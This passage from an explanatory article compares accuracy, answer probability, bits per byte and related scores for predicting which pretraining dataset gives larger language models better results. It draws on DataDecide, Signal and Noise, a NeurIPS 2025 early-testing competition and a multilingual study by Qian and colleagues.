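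The advantage of answer probability disappeared as the small models approached the size of the large ones. Above about a tenth of the large model's compute, accuracy tended to be the better guide, and decisions based on answer probability sometimes got worse. This makes sense because the goal was to predict accuracy, and a model nearly as large as the target has nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, including its tendency to choose particular wrong options.

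The choice of continuous score also matters. Relative probability and the margin over the best wrong option behaved much like accuracy, as expected from Schaeffer and colleagues' results. The total probability of all options did about as well as answer probability, which is odd for a measure of knowledge because the total doesn't depend on which option is correct. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether a model was trained on text from the right domain. If so, answer probability may also work partly because it reflects exposure to suitable training text, and a dataset could score well because it resembles exam answers.

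In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) explain why some scores lead to better decisions. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, each divided by the average score. A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio separates the models by more than the random variation between checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

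They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte. For mathematics and programming, where models normally write a solution, this means measuring the probability of the reference solution. The ratios below are for models with one billion parameters, and the decisions are from 150 million to one billion:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
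|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

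Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, but Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same score for small and large models. The last column therefore seems to show how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, which isn't what a developer who wants correct answers needs to know.

In *DataDecide*, the answer probabilities of small models were almost useless for predicting which dataset would give the large model higher accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and Minerva MATH. When Magnusson and colleagues scored the large models by answer probability too, more than 80% of the predictions were correct. The large gains for mathematics in the table probably also come from scoring the large models this way. The evidence for using answer probability is stronger for programming, where the small models' answer probabilities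 also predicted the large models' accuracy.

Averaging over checkpoints is a simpler way to reduce noise. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, so a comparison of single checkpoints can depend on when training stopped. Heineman and colleagues averaged the last few checkpoints of both the small and the large models. With bits per byte as the metric and small models of 60 million parameters, this raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

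### A competition for early tests

The NeurIPS 2025 competition on early testing gave its participants checkpoints of models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters and asked for science tests that work in the first 200 billion tokens of training. Its baseline was the cloze version of MMLU. Half of a team's result depended on whether test scores rose smoothly during training, 40% on whether the test separated a model trained on scientific text from one trained on general web pages, and 10% on whether it ranked models consistently.

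Two of the winning teams replaced accuracy with the lead of the correct answer over the wrong ones. Team Noor used the lead over the strongest wrong option:

$$\log P(y^* \mid x) - \max_{y \neq y^*} \log P(y \mid x)$$

The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong option. It is positive exactly when the raw score picks the correct answer, and it also shows how far a wrong prediction was from being right. The margin's curves were much smoother than the accuracy curves. Team Morai instead subtracted the average log-probability of the wrong options.

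The results only partly support the summary by TII and the winning teams, which concludes that such scores consistently did better than accuracy. Morai's metric alone scored 0.72 overall on MMLU, while a third team, Shaikespear, scored 0.73 with plain accuracy. Morai reached 0.80 only after keeping just the half of the questions whose correct answers had gained the most probability during training. Choosing questions this way already makes a rising curve likely.

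Shaikespear also tried the length-normalized log-probability of the correct answer, a score that ignores the wrong options. On MMLU-Pro it did worse than accuracy (0.63 against 0.75). It was less smooth and much worse at distinguishing the science-trained model from the web-trained one. The team suspects that superficial features of the text, such as length, influence this kind of score.

### Testing the whole set-up

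Qian and colleagues varied the metric along with the other choices a tester has to make. Their 26 two-billion-parameter models differed only in training data. Each was trained on one language (Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish), using either web text or text machine-translated from English. The researchers evaluated 11 checkpoints of each model, using 80 tasks in total.

They compared eight choices: the number of demonstrations, the number of prompts, the answer format, the correction for length or general likelihood, the metric, two ways of combining results across tasks, and how models generate written answers. One example shows what is at stake. Both of these set-ups used five demonstrations and the best result from several prompts:

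| Choice | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | cloze | letter |
| Metric | accuracy | answer probability |
| Correction | none | per character |
| Rescaling of task scores | chance becomes 0 | mean becomes 0, standard deviation becomes 1 |
| Average over | task categories | tasks |

The two set-ups ranked the six Norwegian models almost in reverse. They disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.6. The model trained on the web collection MADLAD-400 came first in set-up A and last in set-up B, while two models trained on translated text moved from the bottom to the top. The choice of set-up could therefore affect whether a developer decides to use translated training data.

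We can't attribute this reversal to the metric alone, because five choices changed at once. The letter format may well have caused much of it, since small models often can't use the letters.

To separate the choices, Qian and colleagues rated every set-up by three criteria:

- **Monotonicity** is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score, averaged over models. It is 1 if every model's score rises at every checkpoint.
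- **Non-randomness** is the gap between the best model's final score and the chance level, divided by the noise. The noise is the standard deviation over a model's last five checkpoints, averaged over models.
- **Ranking consistency** is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out the early part of training.

They then compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option won, averaging over the three criteria. They repeated this with three larger multilingual models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B:

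| Option | Wins, 2B models | Wins, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Letter format | 20% | 38% |

For the small models, the probability of the correct answer was the better measure in more than 90% of its comparisons on each criterion. Using five demonstrations was better than using none in 70% of comparisons, and using several prompts was better than using one. The set-up that combined the best option for each choice ranked sixth out of 264, so testers lose little by making the choices one at a time.

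PMI did badly on monotonicity, winning only 18% of its comparisons for the small models. This is probably because training also makes the answers more probable without the question, and PMI subtracts that increase. Its score can then stay flat or fall while the model improves. PMI did best on non-randomness, at 66%, but this fell to 17% for the larger models. A correction that raises the accuracy of a finished model can therefore be a poor choice for tracking a model during training.

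The 63% overall win rate for answer probability in larger models is weaker evidence than it looks. Answer probability won 44% of comparisons on monotonicity and 52% on ranking consistency, so its lead must come from non-randomness, where these figures imply a win rate of about 93%. The non-randomness criterion favours answer probability by construction, because Qian and colleagues set the chance level for answer probability at 0. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens of four characters each would have a per-character score of $50{,}000^{-1/4}$, or about 0.07. In the outer core example, the per-character score is already 0.68 at the first checkpoint, when the correct answer has a probability of 0.1%.

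Qian and colleagues point out a similar effect for prompts. Taking the best result from several prompts raises even a guessing model's score, so it increases the distance from chance without adding information. These effects don't change the conclusion for the small models, because answer probability was also clearly better on the other two criteria. There is little reason to prefer answer probability to accuracy for the larger models.

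The paper calls the differences between small and larger models suggestive, since it tested only three larger models. These also had 60 to 150 times as much training data as the small ones, so either size or training data could explain the differences. The best options also varied by language. In Norwegian, the larger models gave the clearest signal with the hybrid format, and accuracy was the metric with the highest win rate.

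A more basic limit is that a steady signal may not be valid. A score that measured only how fluently a model writes Norwegian would rise throughout training, stay well above chance and rank the models consistently, without testing any knowledge. Answer probability is more vulnerable to this problem than accuracy, because training text that resembles the answers in style can make both right and wrong options more probable. This raises answer probability but may leave accuracy unchanged. Qian and colleagues didn't train large models on the same datasets, so they can't check whether the recommended set-up would have picked the best one. *DataDecide* includes that check, but only for models of up to one billion parameters and mostly on English multiple-choice tests.

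Developers can compute answer probability and accuracy from the same model run. If both favour the same dataset, the choice of metric doesn't matter. If they disagree and accuracy is near chance, answer probability is the better guide, preferably measured in the cloze format. If accuracy is well above chance and they still disagree, it's worth training larger models on both datasets before choosing.
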